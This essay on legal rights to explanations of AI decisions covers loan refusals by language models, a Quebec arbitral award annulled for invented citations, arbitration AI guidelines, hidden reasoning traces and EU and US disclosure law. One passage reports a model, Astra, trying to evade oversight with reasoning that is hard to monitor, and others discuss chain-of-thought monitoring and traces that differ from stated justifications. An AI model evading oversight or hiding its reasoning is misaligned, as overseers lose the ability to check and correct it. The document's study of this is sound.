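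It would also settle most questions about the bank. The bank should disclose its lending policy, its instructions to the model and any cut-off score in the surrounding software, because these are all rules, even if the bank calls them part of the model's reasoning. Patterns that nobody adopted are harder to disclose. Arcuschin and colleagues found that religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions by comparing those decisions, and a bank that had never made the comparison could not list the pattern in a letter. Process disclosure will miss such patterns unless the law also requires tests across many applications. Human loan officers have unacknowledged habits too, and people disagree about whether a machine should have to meet a higher standard.

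Experience since 2020 suggests that a duty to publish "criteria" is too vague. A regional education office, DRAIO des Hauts de France, was still explaining the duty to institutions in its *MÉMO n°7* (2025). In a written answer in the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said that each course must publish a report, available to the next year's applicants, on how it examined applications. But a member of the Assemblée complained in 2025 that a Senate report two years earlier had found serious gaps in transparency, and that the auditors' call to publish the local algorithms had produced no result.

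AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026) covers a later report by two members of parliament. They wanted courses to disclose the stage at which they consider each criterion, and proposed a database of local algorithms that institutions could consult. They also proposed removing the name of the applicant's school from the file, where it remained six years after the auditors had objected to its use. The four-part French checklist would require more disclosure, because courses would have to give the weights as well as the names of their criteria.

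### An award with invented authorities

A Canadian case shows how much a party can discover from published reasons alone. Centre de Santé Osman, an adult residential care provider in Quebec, claimed about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority. The contract gave it 90 days to send a notice of disagreement, but its association sent one almost three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, rejected the claim as late.

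On 22 April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The judgment goes through his footnotes one by one. Nobody could find an article he attributed to a legal scholar. Three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. A legal publisher confirmed that an arbitral award he cited did not exist either. A real decision had a similar reference, but it concerned a time limit in the Labour Code, and he had cited the award for a contractual time limit. These were the only authorities he used to support his own reasoning. The others appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

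The parties looked up the arbitrator's citations, and nobody had to question him about his deliberations or obtain his drafts. The health authority argued that the judge needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI, but the judge thought the references were enough to prove it on the balance of probabilities. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up checking the result. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this seems to be the first time a state court has annulled an award drafted by AI.

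The judge also used the secrecy of deliberations against the arbitrator. In the Canadian and Singaporean cases discussed earlier, secrecy protected decision-makers from questions. In Quebec, an arbitrator also has a duty to keep deliberations confidential. The Court of Appeal had explained that an arbitrator must not discuss a case with outsiders once he has begun deliberating, so that the award reflects only the arbitrators' opinions. The Superior Court of Quebec treated that duty as a reason to forbid delegation, and added that a decision-maker may breach it simply by typing a case into an AI tool.

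The judge gave another reason, quoting *Baker* on how writing reasons improves a decision. If it does, an arbitrator who hands over the drafting also loses a chance to change his mind. This makes reasons and deliberation harder to separate, because writing the reasons is part of deliberating. It does little to weaken the disclosure rule, since the parties can still have the finished reasons without the drafts.

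The parties lost confidence in the award because of how the arbitrator had apparently produced it. The annulment did not depend on the result being wrong, since a Quebec court can't annul an award for an ordinary error of law. The Court of Appeal had already enforced a 120-day contractual notice period in a construction case, so the arbitrator could have cited a real decision for much of what he said.

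The case is weaker evidence for relying on reasons than it first appears. The arbitrator was caught because the citations were false, and a model with a good legal database might have produced an award with genuine ones. The parties would then have had no false citations to find, even if he had delegated just as much. The false citations are also better evidence that he failed to check them than that he delegated the decision. The judge limited the ruling, allowing that decision-makers may use research assistants and clerks, and that an award might survive if AI played a minor part in drafting it.

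A court doesn't need to rely on such clues when it has evidence of who made the decision. The health authority cited two immigration cases in which applicants had objected to an official's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays information from their files. The judge distinguished those cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. A process record should include facts such as who made the decision.

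### What arbitrators should disclose about AI

Arbitration bodies have begun to ask arbitrators to disclose such facts before the award. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about any AI tool they want to use, and not to use it if the parties disagree about it. Its model agreement requires the tribunal to disclose any use of AI in advance.

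Ciarb also offers a model order for "high risk" uses, including those that might let AI influence the award. The tribunal must name the tool, describe the use and give the parties 14 days to comment. The order is looser than the guideline itself because it then lets the tribunal proceed over their objections if it issues a written decision explaining how it will limit the risks.

*AAAi Standards for AI in ADR*, from the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR), is briefer. It asks arbitrators to tell participants how AI informs their process, without specifying when or in what detail. Speakers quoted in AAA-ICDR's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* (2025) wanted tribunals to disclose intended uses at the outset and step back if the parties objected. They wanted less disclosure about routine productivity tools than about tools that shape legal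 reasoning or draft the award.

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines focus on information that AI brings in from outside the case file. An arbitrator should tell the parties before relying on it and, where practical, let them comment. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre gives arbitrators the most discretion, letting them decide whether to disclose at all, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026).

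Of these, Ciarb's model agreement would have helped the parties in Quebec most, because they could have objected before the arbitrator used the tool. The agreement might matter less where the parties had chosen AI themselves, because much of the Quebec judge's reasoning rested on their right to a decision by the person they had picked. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes one such option, an AI arbitrator that the American association launched in November 2025 for certain kinds of case.

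Ciarb's model agreement lets the tribunal require a party to disclose the prompts it gave to an AI tool, so that others can reproduce the output, but it places no matching duty on the arbitrators. This makes sense if the arbitrators' prompts are part of their deliberations, since asking a model to find weaknesses in the claimant's case reveals something about what an arbitrator thinks of it. But the parties then have to rely on his own description of how he used the tool, and if he gives none, they can only check his citations.

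## The case for opening a model's reasoning to inspection

Courts keep deliberations secret mostly for reasons that concern people. An arbitrator's prompts to an AI tool may deserve secrecy because they reveal what he thinks of the case. At the hypothetical bank, the model weighed the van buyer's application and no employee read it, so there are no employee's deliberations to protect. If the courts' reasons don't apply to a machine, the bank needs some other ground for withholding the reasoning trace.

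### Judicial secrecy applied to a machine

Judges are allowed secrecy mainly to protect their independence, so that nobody can punish or reward them for how they reached a decision. A model has no salary or career to lose, so it needs no protection from reprisals. It also isn't independent. The bank writes its instructions, and the company that trained it can change how the next version behaves, so the worry about outside influence is a reason for disclosure. If the bank had told the model to be stricter with certain postcodes, the process record ought to list that instruction, and the trace would give an auditor one way to check the record.

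Secrecy also spares decision-makers the burden of testifying. Disclosing a model's reasoning doesn't impose that burden, because the model generated its trace before the decision and the provider can copy it without interrupting the model's other work. The burden falls instead on whoever has to read the trace.

The case for inspection assumes that models reason in readable text. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra did more of its thinking beyond human oversight than earlier models did. According to TNW (2026), when Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting" on the subject. Still, if models come to do much of their reasoning in a form nobody can read, a right to see the trace will be less useful.

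The concern about finality is harder to dismiss, because an applicant could base a complaint on any sentence in the trace that favors her. But a court could treat reasoning that the model abandoned like the changed draft in *Ellis-Don*, which did not by itself show impropriety. Reopening a loan decision is also much cheaper than reopening a trial.

Judges are given privacy partly because people have grounds to trust them. A judge is publicly appointed, puts her name to her judgments, can face a complaint if she misbehaves, and has to explain her reasoning. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists among the requirements of a fair process that people can understand the reasoning behind a judgment, and that the parties and the public can scrutinise each step. This kind of standing makes it easier to presume that a tribunal acted properly. Nobody appointed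 the bank's model or can discipline it. The bank is answerable for the refusal, but the model did the weighing, and the bank may not have a record of it.

The bank's credit committee would have no deliberative secrecy under *Laval*, and it would be odd if the bank could gain that secrecy by replacing the committee with software.

### The reply about candour

The best argument for keeping reasoning traces hidden is that exposure may make them less candid, just as a judge who expects an audience may write guarded notes. Although a model doesn't get embarrassed, the company that trains it might, and the company can change what the model writes. Training that rewards or punishes the content of a trace can make the trace less informative.

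In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, OpenAI said it hoped to monitor the model's reasoning traces for signs that it was, for example, trying to manipulate the user. For that to work, it said, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the traces to comply with its policies. It hid the traces from users because it didn't want them to see reasoning that it had not trained in this way.

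This argument has a gap, since a provider can show people a trace without training the model on their reactions. OpenAI could have published o1's traces and put up with some embarrassing text. But the argument is quite believable as a prediction about companies. Once customers can read traces, their complaints about rude or alarming ones will reach the people who do the training.

The strength of that pressure depends on who reads the traces. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality won't post an embarrassing sentence on social media, so the candour argument is much stronger against publishing traces than against inspecting them. Models might also adapt their traces to an audience without any new training. Before Astra, OpenAI tested how well models could control their own traces and concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring for now.

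### What the leading providers show

Whatever the law ought to require, the bank can only hand over what it has, which for most of the leading models is at best a summary of the model's reasoning.

Anthropic does not return the raw reasoning trace for any Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2. The newer models return no readable reasoning by default, but a customer can ask for a summary written by a different model. Anthropic says summarising prevents misuse, and leaving out the summary lets the answer start sooner. Claude Fable 5.2 may refuse if an employee asks it to set out its internal reasoning in the reply.

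OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and provides a summary on request, though it may first require the customer to verify its organisation. In 2024 it said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the traces, and said he was unhappy with the decision to withhold them. OpenAI's current documentation is more explicit and describes safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually better, model. One safeguard drops the earlier reasoning if a conversation moves to a different organisation.

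According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers using the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models can request summaries of the models' reasoning, but the reasoning itself comes back encrypted. Google does not give a reason for this in that document.

By contrast, *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that the company's V4 models return the chain of thought alongside the answer. OpenAI itself does something similar with gpt-oss, a family of models that other companies can run on their own computers. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those companies can pass on the raw trace, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for the time being. So a bank that wanted to give applicants their traces could choose a model that allows it, though it might have to accept a less capable one.

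### What an outside researcher can see

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) encountered these limits when they studied GPT-5.4 in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. They collected 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. The model received the facts of each case, wrote a legal assessment, and predicted whether the court had found a violation. The researchers tried three sets of instructions. Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments with the court's reasoning in 22 of the cases.

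The researchers could see everything they sent to the model and everything in its final answer. They could also tell from the bill that the model had generated an average of between 1,709 and 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the instructions, compared with roughly 960 to 1,340 tokens of visible assessment. OpenAI's summaries of this reasoning were empty in 50, 20 and 7 per cent of cases under the three sets of instructions.

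The team therefore scored only the visible assessment. It compared the hidden reasoning to a student's notes during an exam, or to the court's own undisclosed deliberations. Scoring only the visible text was a sensible way to run the study, but the comparison doesn't justify keeping the reasoning hidden. The researchers call the missing text a limit on disclosure, and warn that the reasons stated in a fluent assessment may not be the ones that produced the decision.

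One of their cases concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. Under one set of instructions, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. A firm finding of unlawfulness would have been enough to establish a violation, but the model went on to the later steps of the legal test without relying on one. The hidden text might have shown whether the model had dropped the finding or had never made one. Without it, the researchers could only criticise the assessment as vague.

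The results as a whole are more informative. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 77 to 82 per cent of the 22 cases, while always guessing "violation" would have scored 77 per cent. The thoroughness of the written reasoning had almost no relation to whether the prediction was right. The model may have been relying on the usual outcome while writing out a careful legal test. Twenty-two cases are too few to establish that, and outsiders can't inspect the trace for signs of such a habit, though it might not have mentioned one anyway.

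### Traces and justifications under questioning

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) found that a model's reasoning trace often differs from the reasons it states to the reader. The researchers gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. Each model reasoned first, then gave a verdict and a justification for the reader. Hiding the trace therefore matters more than it would if the trace only repeated the justification at greater length.

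Another stage tested how well the argument in each text could be defended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in the trace and in the justification, such as an argument from consequences, and adapted the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma. The original model then answered the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored whether the claims in the answers were reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. When the two models disagreed about whether a defence had failed, a person decided. This produced 6,778 sets of scores.

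Across the eight models the researchers could compare, the reasoning traces scored higher on average than the polished justifications that followed them on all seven measures. The gaps ranged from 0.002 to 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest, for the relevance of individual answers, could easily be due to chance. These differences are too small to justify requiring disclosure on their own.

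Henselmans and colleagues are also unsure what caused the results. They think models write justifications in a style meant for users, which tends to leave out the trade-offs and possible failures that the scoring rewards. The method may also have favoured the traces. To question a model about its trace, the researchers had to paste the trace back into the conversation, so the model could see both texts, whereas it could see only the justification when defending the justification. They have not ruled this out, and suggest testing it by pasting the justification back in the same way.

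Length doesn't seem to explain the result. Most traces were longer than the justifications, but GLM 5.1, whose traces were the longest relative to its justifications, showed the smallest advantage for traces on the overall scores. The texts scored for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were shorter than its justifications and still did better, though they were the provider's summaries of its traces. The team also had only summaries for Gemini, and it had to leave GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because OpenAI encrypts the whole trace.

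The change in the type of argument matters more for disclosure than the scores do. Depending on the model, the main argument in the trace differed from the one in the justification in about 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the traces and 16 per cent of the justifications. One model did all the labelling, so inconsistent labels may account for some of this. Even so, a person who sees only the justification may spend her time answering an argument that played little part in the trace. For instance, the reason given in the van buyer's letter is a bad month, but the trace might have been mostly about how cautious the policy is meant to be. Experiments on faithfulness address the separate question of whether either argument caused the refusal.

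### Different access for different people

Someone could accept most of this and still not want the bank to send every applicant a trace. Tiered access is a middle course. The applicant would get the process record and the stated reasons, and an auditor could read the traces from a sample of the bank's decisions. If the applicant disputed the refusal, a judge could read her trace in private, as the magistrate judge was to do with the arbitrator's records in the Nebraska case.

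The applicant should not have to meet the Canadian threshold for questioning a tribunal, because that threshold protects interests that a model doesn't have. She should be able to inspect the model's reasoning if no employee read her file and she has a specific question, such as whether the model misread her payslips. An auditor should be able to inspect it even without suspecting that something went wrong.

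Internal notes can reveal things that a polished letter leaves out, as the officer's notes did in *Baker*. An auditor who saw the church mentioned in several loan traces could delete the sentence about it from those applications and run them again to see whether the decisions changed. The auditor would have to run some of these tests even if no trace mentioned the church, because in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, most responses did not cite religion when it changed the decision.

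Anthropic and OpenAI can already send a customer, such as the bank, an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning for the model to use later in the conversation. The bank could store that copy with the loan file. When a customer sends Anthropic's version back, the company can verify that Claude generated it, which would help to show that nobody had rewritten the trace after a complaint. But the bank can't read the copy, and the providers didn't design it for use in court. A law on tiered access would therefore have to bind the provider as well as the bank, and require the provider to keep the means of decrypting a trace for as long as an applicant can sue.

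Privacy is an objection to keeping all this text. The applicant's bank statements name other people, and a model may draw its own inferences from them. For example, it may infer from regular payments to a clinic that she is ill. Storing every trace would leave the bank with many such guesses. The bank could delete the traces once the time for complaints has passed, and remove names before an auditor reads them. The guesses are also a reason to allow inspection, because the applicant can't correct a guess she doesn't know about.

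The bank has little claim to trade secrecy over the trace, since it should disclose its policy and its instructions to the model anyway. The provider has a better claim, because a trace shows how its model works through a problem, and rivals can train on that. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains that the less of its output a provider shows, the harder it is for others to copy the model's reasoning into their own models. This is a serious objection to publishing millions of traces, but a weak one to letting a judge read a single trace. An auditor's sample might be large enough to be worth stealing, so the auditor might have to read it on the provider's computers.

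Private inspection also disadvantages the applicant, who can't respond to text she hasn't seen. A judge reading alone could easily miss that the trace names the wrong employer, which the applicant would notice at once. Once she has a genuine dispute with the bank, she or her lawyer should normally be able to read her trace, with other people's details removed, if they promise not to pass it on. This would bring back some of the pressure on providers to tidy up what their models write, though far less than if every customer could read every trace.

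## What AI transparency law requires today

The European Union's (EU) main rules on explaining automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted years before language models could decide loan applications. If the van buyer's bank were in Vienna, Articles 13 and 14 would require the bank to tell her that it makes automated decisions, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her. Article 13 covers data that the bank collects from her, such as the application form, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the credit report. After the refusal, she could ask for the same information under Article 15, along with a copy of her personal data.

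Article 22 restricts automated decisions themselves. The bank may make one only if it is necessary for a contract with her, legislation authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, she can give her side, contest the refusal and ask for an employee to intervene. The bank also may not base an automated decision on her religion, except under narrow conditions. If the sentence about the church contributed to the refusal, she could have a strong claim, but she would first have to find out that it did.

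The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has since passed legislation relaxing its rules on automated decisions.

### A phone contract at ten euros a month

The leading case on Article 15 is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

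CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she couldn't tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score.

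CK had won, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already complied. She challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was accurate.

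The information the agency sent CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. This discrepancy gave the Vienna court reason to want a way for people to check what they were told. Without one, it reasoned, any company could answer a request with false information. It asked the Court of Justice how much Article 15 required.

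The judges ruled in February 2025 that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach that result. The judges took this phrase partly from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". They also relied on the purpose of the right, since CK could hardly contest a decision under Article 22 without understanding the reasons for it.

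A company can't satisfy this duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, because the judges thought neither would be concise and intelligible, as the GDPR requires. It also can't excuse itself by pointing out that its system is complicated. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

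EU law requires the invented bank to send much of the process record and an intelligible account of the reasons. It doesn't require the reasoning trace or measurements of the model's internal computation. A bank that sent only several hundred words of trace would probably fail the conciseness test.

The van buyer might still obtain parts of the trace through Article 15, which separately gives her access to her personal data. The judges said that CK could use it to see the credit profile that the agency had generated about her. A guess in the trace about the van buyer's health would be personal data in much the same sense. The bank could reply that she may have the guess but not the text around it, or that the text is the provider's trade secret. The judgment doesn't deal with reasoning traces, so it doesn't settle the question, but the argument for access seems reasonable.

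### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law barred access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see, and it may withhold a particular item entirely.

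This arrangement resembles the tiered access that would suit reasoning traces. A regulator's staff are bound by professional secrecy, so a company can show them its formula without revealing it to competitors. It also means that the company, which benefits from secrecy, doesn't decide what stays secret. In CK's case, only the agency had seen both the formula and her score, and challenging its account had taken years of litigation.

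### When an employee signs the refusal

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank has some incentive to have an employee approve each loan refusal. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. If a bank runs its own model and gives an employee real power to overrule it, the bank's decisions would still fall outside the article.

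Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further. It covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person takes part, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for companies that use AI systems. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This gives her a right to process and reasons, but not to the trace or the mechanism. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would still govern a refusal like the van buyer's.

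It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed much of the Act. It did not change the text of Article 86 or delay the chapter that contains it. But the rules for classifying these uses as high-risk, and the main duties that follow, now apply only from 2 December 2027. The delay covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

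A refused borrower could argue that she already has the right to an explanation, because Article 86 refers to a list in an annex and nobody postponed the annex. The bank could answer that no system on the list counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Another amendment favours the bank. For high-risk systems already in use before the new date, the Act will apply only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, apart from its outright prohibitions and a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. It would be strange if the borrower had a right to an explanation of a decision made with a system that the rest of the Act did not yet cover. On the bank's reading, a private lender that kept an old system unchanged might not have to give her an explanation even in 2028.

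Borrowers may not need to wait, because the EU's new consumer credit directive applies from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, they can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. An opinion available on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, treats a similarly worded Dutch proposal as equivalent in substance to Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. The directive seems broader in at least one respect, since the assessment only has to involve automated processing.

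The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would not change the right that CK used. According to a report by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026), experts were particularly concerned about several of the changes, including those to the safeguards for automated decisions. They also criticized the Commission for not carrying out a formal impact assessment. The proposal was still under discussion when the report appeared in May 2026.

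### The Dutch regulator's draft

*Dun & Bradstreet* left companies to work out what a concise account of procedure and principles looks like. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, released 31 pages of draft guidance meant to answer this, and it took comments until 26 May. The authority said it would publish the final guidance later in the year, in a notice for a May workshop at CPDP, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

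Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation in the draft. Everyone should get a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data the organisation may use and the overall weight of each factor. A person who asks should also get a specific explanation of her own case, including the personal data that served as factors, the weight of each factor in her decision, intermediate steps such as scores, and the connection between her data and the outcome.

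The authority therefore wants some of the mechanism disclosed, as well as the process and reasons. Weights and intermediate scores are closer to the Vienna expert's list than to anything the Court of Justice expressly required. To keep the result readable, the draft recommends a layered explanation, with a short overview first and the details a click away.

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority ranks models by how easily an organisation can explain them. Short lists of rules and small formulas are the most transparent. The draft gives the example of a formula that predicts house prices in Groningen by starting at €100,000 and adding €5,000 for each square metre. Long rule lists and large decision trees come next, since an organisation can make them transparent with some work. Opaque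 models come last, because many factors interact in them and no current technique can recover how the inputs relate to the output.

The draft suggests factor weighting and counterfactual explanation for the models in between. Suppose the bank scored the van buyer with a formula instead of a language model. The formula starts at 50 points, adds 4 for each year in the applicant's current job, and subtracts 1 for each percentage point of income that goes on debt. The bank approves anyone with at least 30 points. The van buyer has been in her job for four years and spends 38 per cent of her income on debt, so she scores 50 + 16 − 38 = 28, two points short.

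Factor weighting compares her with a reference point, such as the average applicant. If that applicant has five years in the job and a ratio of 28 per cent, he scores 42. Her shorter time in the job accounts for 4 of the 14 points between them, and her debts for the other 10. The bank would tell her that her debts counted most.

For a counterfactual explanation, the bank works out what would have got her to 30. Either a ratio of 36 per cent or another six months in her job would have been enough. Her debts have the larger weight, but she may find it easier to wait until September and apply again.

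With a formula this simple, both answers are exact. For a complicated model, the bank would have to estimate the weights with tools such as SHAP or LIME. SHAP averages a factor's effect over different combinations of the other factors, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to hers. The bank would use counterfactual tests to produce the other kind of explanation. The authority warns that organisations may need to add other information, because these techniques don't yet explain a decision completely enough for the person to check it.

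The draft cites a case in which a Finnish lender's system automatically rejected a man's loan application. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. He would not have learned this if the lender had told him only that his score was too low.

The draft allows an organisation to withhold information to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the system, but the organisation must point to a concrete risk. It must still explain as much as it can, say that it has withheld something and why, and tell the person how to complain.

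### What the draft would mean for a language model

The authority doubts that anyone can adequately explain an opaque model. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) says that the draft's example is large neural networks, and that organisations using them for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duties under the GDPR. Under the draft, organisations should determine whether they can meet these duties before they start using such a model. A bank in Amsterdam following this advice would not let a language model refuse loans on its own.

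The authority also says that the bank can't produce a valid explanation under the GDPR by simply asking a language model to explain itself, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. Its example is a model that answers 3 when asked for the root of 9, and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation is correct and justifies the answer, but it contains nothing about how the system produced the answer. The draft cites a 2024 academic paper for the general claim that language models can't explain themselves, though other researchers dispute how far that is true.

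A narrower claim is enough for the legal conclusion. The bank must tell the applicant what it actually did with her data. If an employee pastes in the model's answer without testing it, the bank has no basis for vouching for the answer, even if it is correct. The same would apply to a passage copied from the reasoning trace, although the authority's statement is about explanations given on request.

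It is less clear whether the bank could comply by testing the model. The Court of Justice was willing to accept an explanation of how different data would have changed a credit profile, and the bank can produce that kind of explanation for a language model. It could run the application twenty times with a smaller loan and twenty times without the sentence about the church, then report how often the model approved each version. A national court might well accept that, even if the Dutch authority would want more.

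The draft cites an Amsterdam court's ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. But the model's decision can vary from run to run, so the bank often couldn't truthfully say that a smaller loan would have been approved. It would do better to give the number of approvals out of twenty runs.

### American rules on reasons

In the United States, a lender's duty to explain a refusal is decades older than the GDPR and applies whether or not a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that denies credit to a consumer must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

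The reasons can be very short. Regulation B includes a sample form on which the lender ticks a box, and for the van buyer it would probably tick "excessive obligations in relation to income". Under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The van buyer would get no weights, counterfactual or description of the procedure. If her credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would also entitle her to the name of the agency that supplied it.

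However, the commentary requires even a short statement of reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A bank that sent the tick-box form when the church had been the deciding factor would have given a false reason, and would also have discriminated on grounds of religion, which the Act forbids.

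This is difficult for a bank that uses a language model, because the bank may not know which factors mattered. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to identify the reasons. This resembled the Dutch authority's view of opaque models, although the lender has to identify only a few principal reasons.

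California's privacy regulator has written rules that are closer to the GDPR. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person can then ask what the business used the technology for, how the technology processed her information to generate an output about her, and how the business used that output in the decision. These questions are mainly about process, though a business may answer with some information about the mechanism, namely the parameters behind the output. It does not have to reveal trade secrets.

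The rules would help a rejected job applicant more than the van buyer. California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. The van buyer would have to rely on Regulation B.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required a company, after an adverse decision, to disclose the principal reasons, how much and in what way the AI system contributed, what types of data the system processed, and where the data came from. The legislature postponed the Act and addressed the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189.

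### Whether the applicant could find a mistake

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to tell if the agency had based its decision on what it told her. The Court of Justice answered this together with the other questions about Article 15. It required the agency to describe what it had actually done and explain why the result it sent her differed from the actual assessment, but did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores. CK would still have to take much of the explanation on trust, or persuade a regulator or judge to check it.

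Suppose a programming error makes the bank's software subtract 2 points for each percentage point of debt instead of 1. The van buyer's neighbour has the same debts as she does but has been in his job for five years, so he should score 50 + 20 − 38 = 32 and get the loan. Instead he scores −6, and the bank refuses him. When he asks why, the bank tests its software and tells him that his debts counted most and that a debt ratio of 20 per cent would have got him the loan.

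All of that is true of the software as it ran. His data are also correct, so checking them would turn up nothing wrong. The explanation may well satisfy a court that wants something concise and intelligible, and he may spend years paying off debts that should not have stopped him. If he had his score and the formula the bank meant to use, he could find the error with a pocket calculator.

The Court of Justice said that a formula is a poor explanation for most people, but a formula can be good evidence. The Court objected to a company sending a complex formula and nothing else, so a regulator could ask for the formula in a second layer, behind the plain summary. A list of other applicants' scores would also let the neighbour catch the error, because he would see people with similar finances scoring far higher. Since the list would contain other people's data, a regulator would often have to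 make the comparison for him.

The supervisory route also has a weakness, because it works only if somebody uses it. PPC Land mentions a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five did not know they could ask for a person to intervene in an automated decision. Someone who receives a clear and plausible letter has even less reason to complain to a regulator. Regulators can investigate without a complaint, but they can't recalculate every refused loan.

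If the bank used a language model, it would have no intended formula to compare with the results, and almost any refusal of a borderline applicant would look consistent with its policy. A description of the bank's principles would probably also leave out the sentence about the church. The Finnish borrower was luckier because his lender had chosen to score sex and language and could see the effect in its own system.

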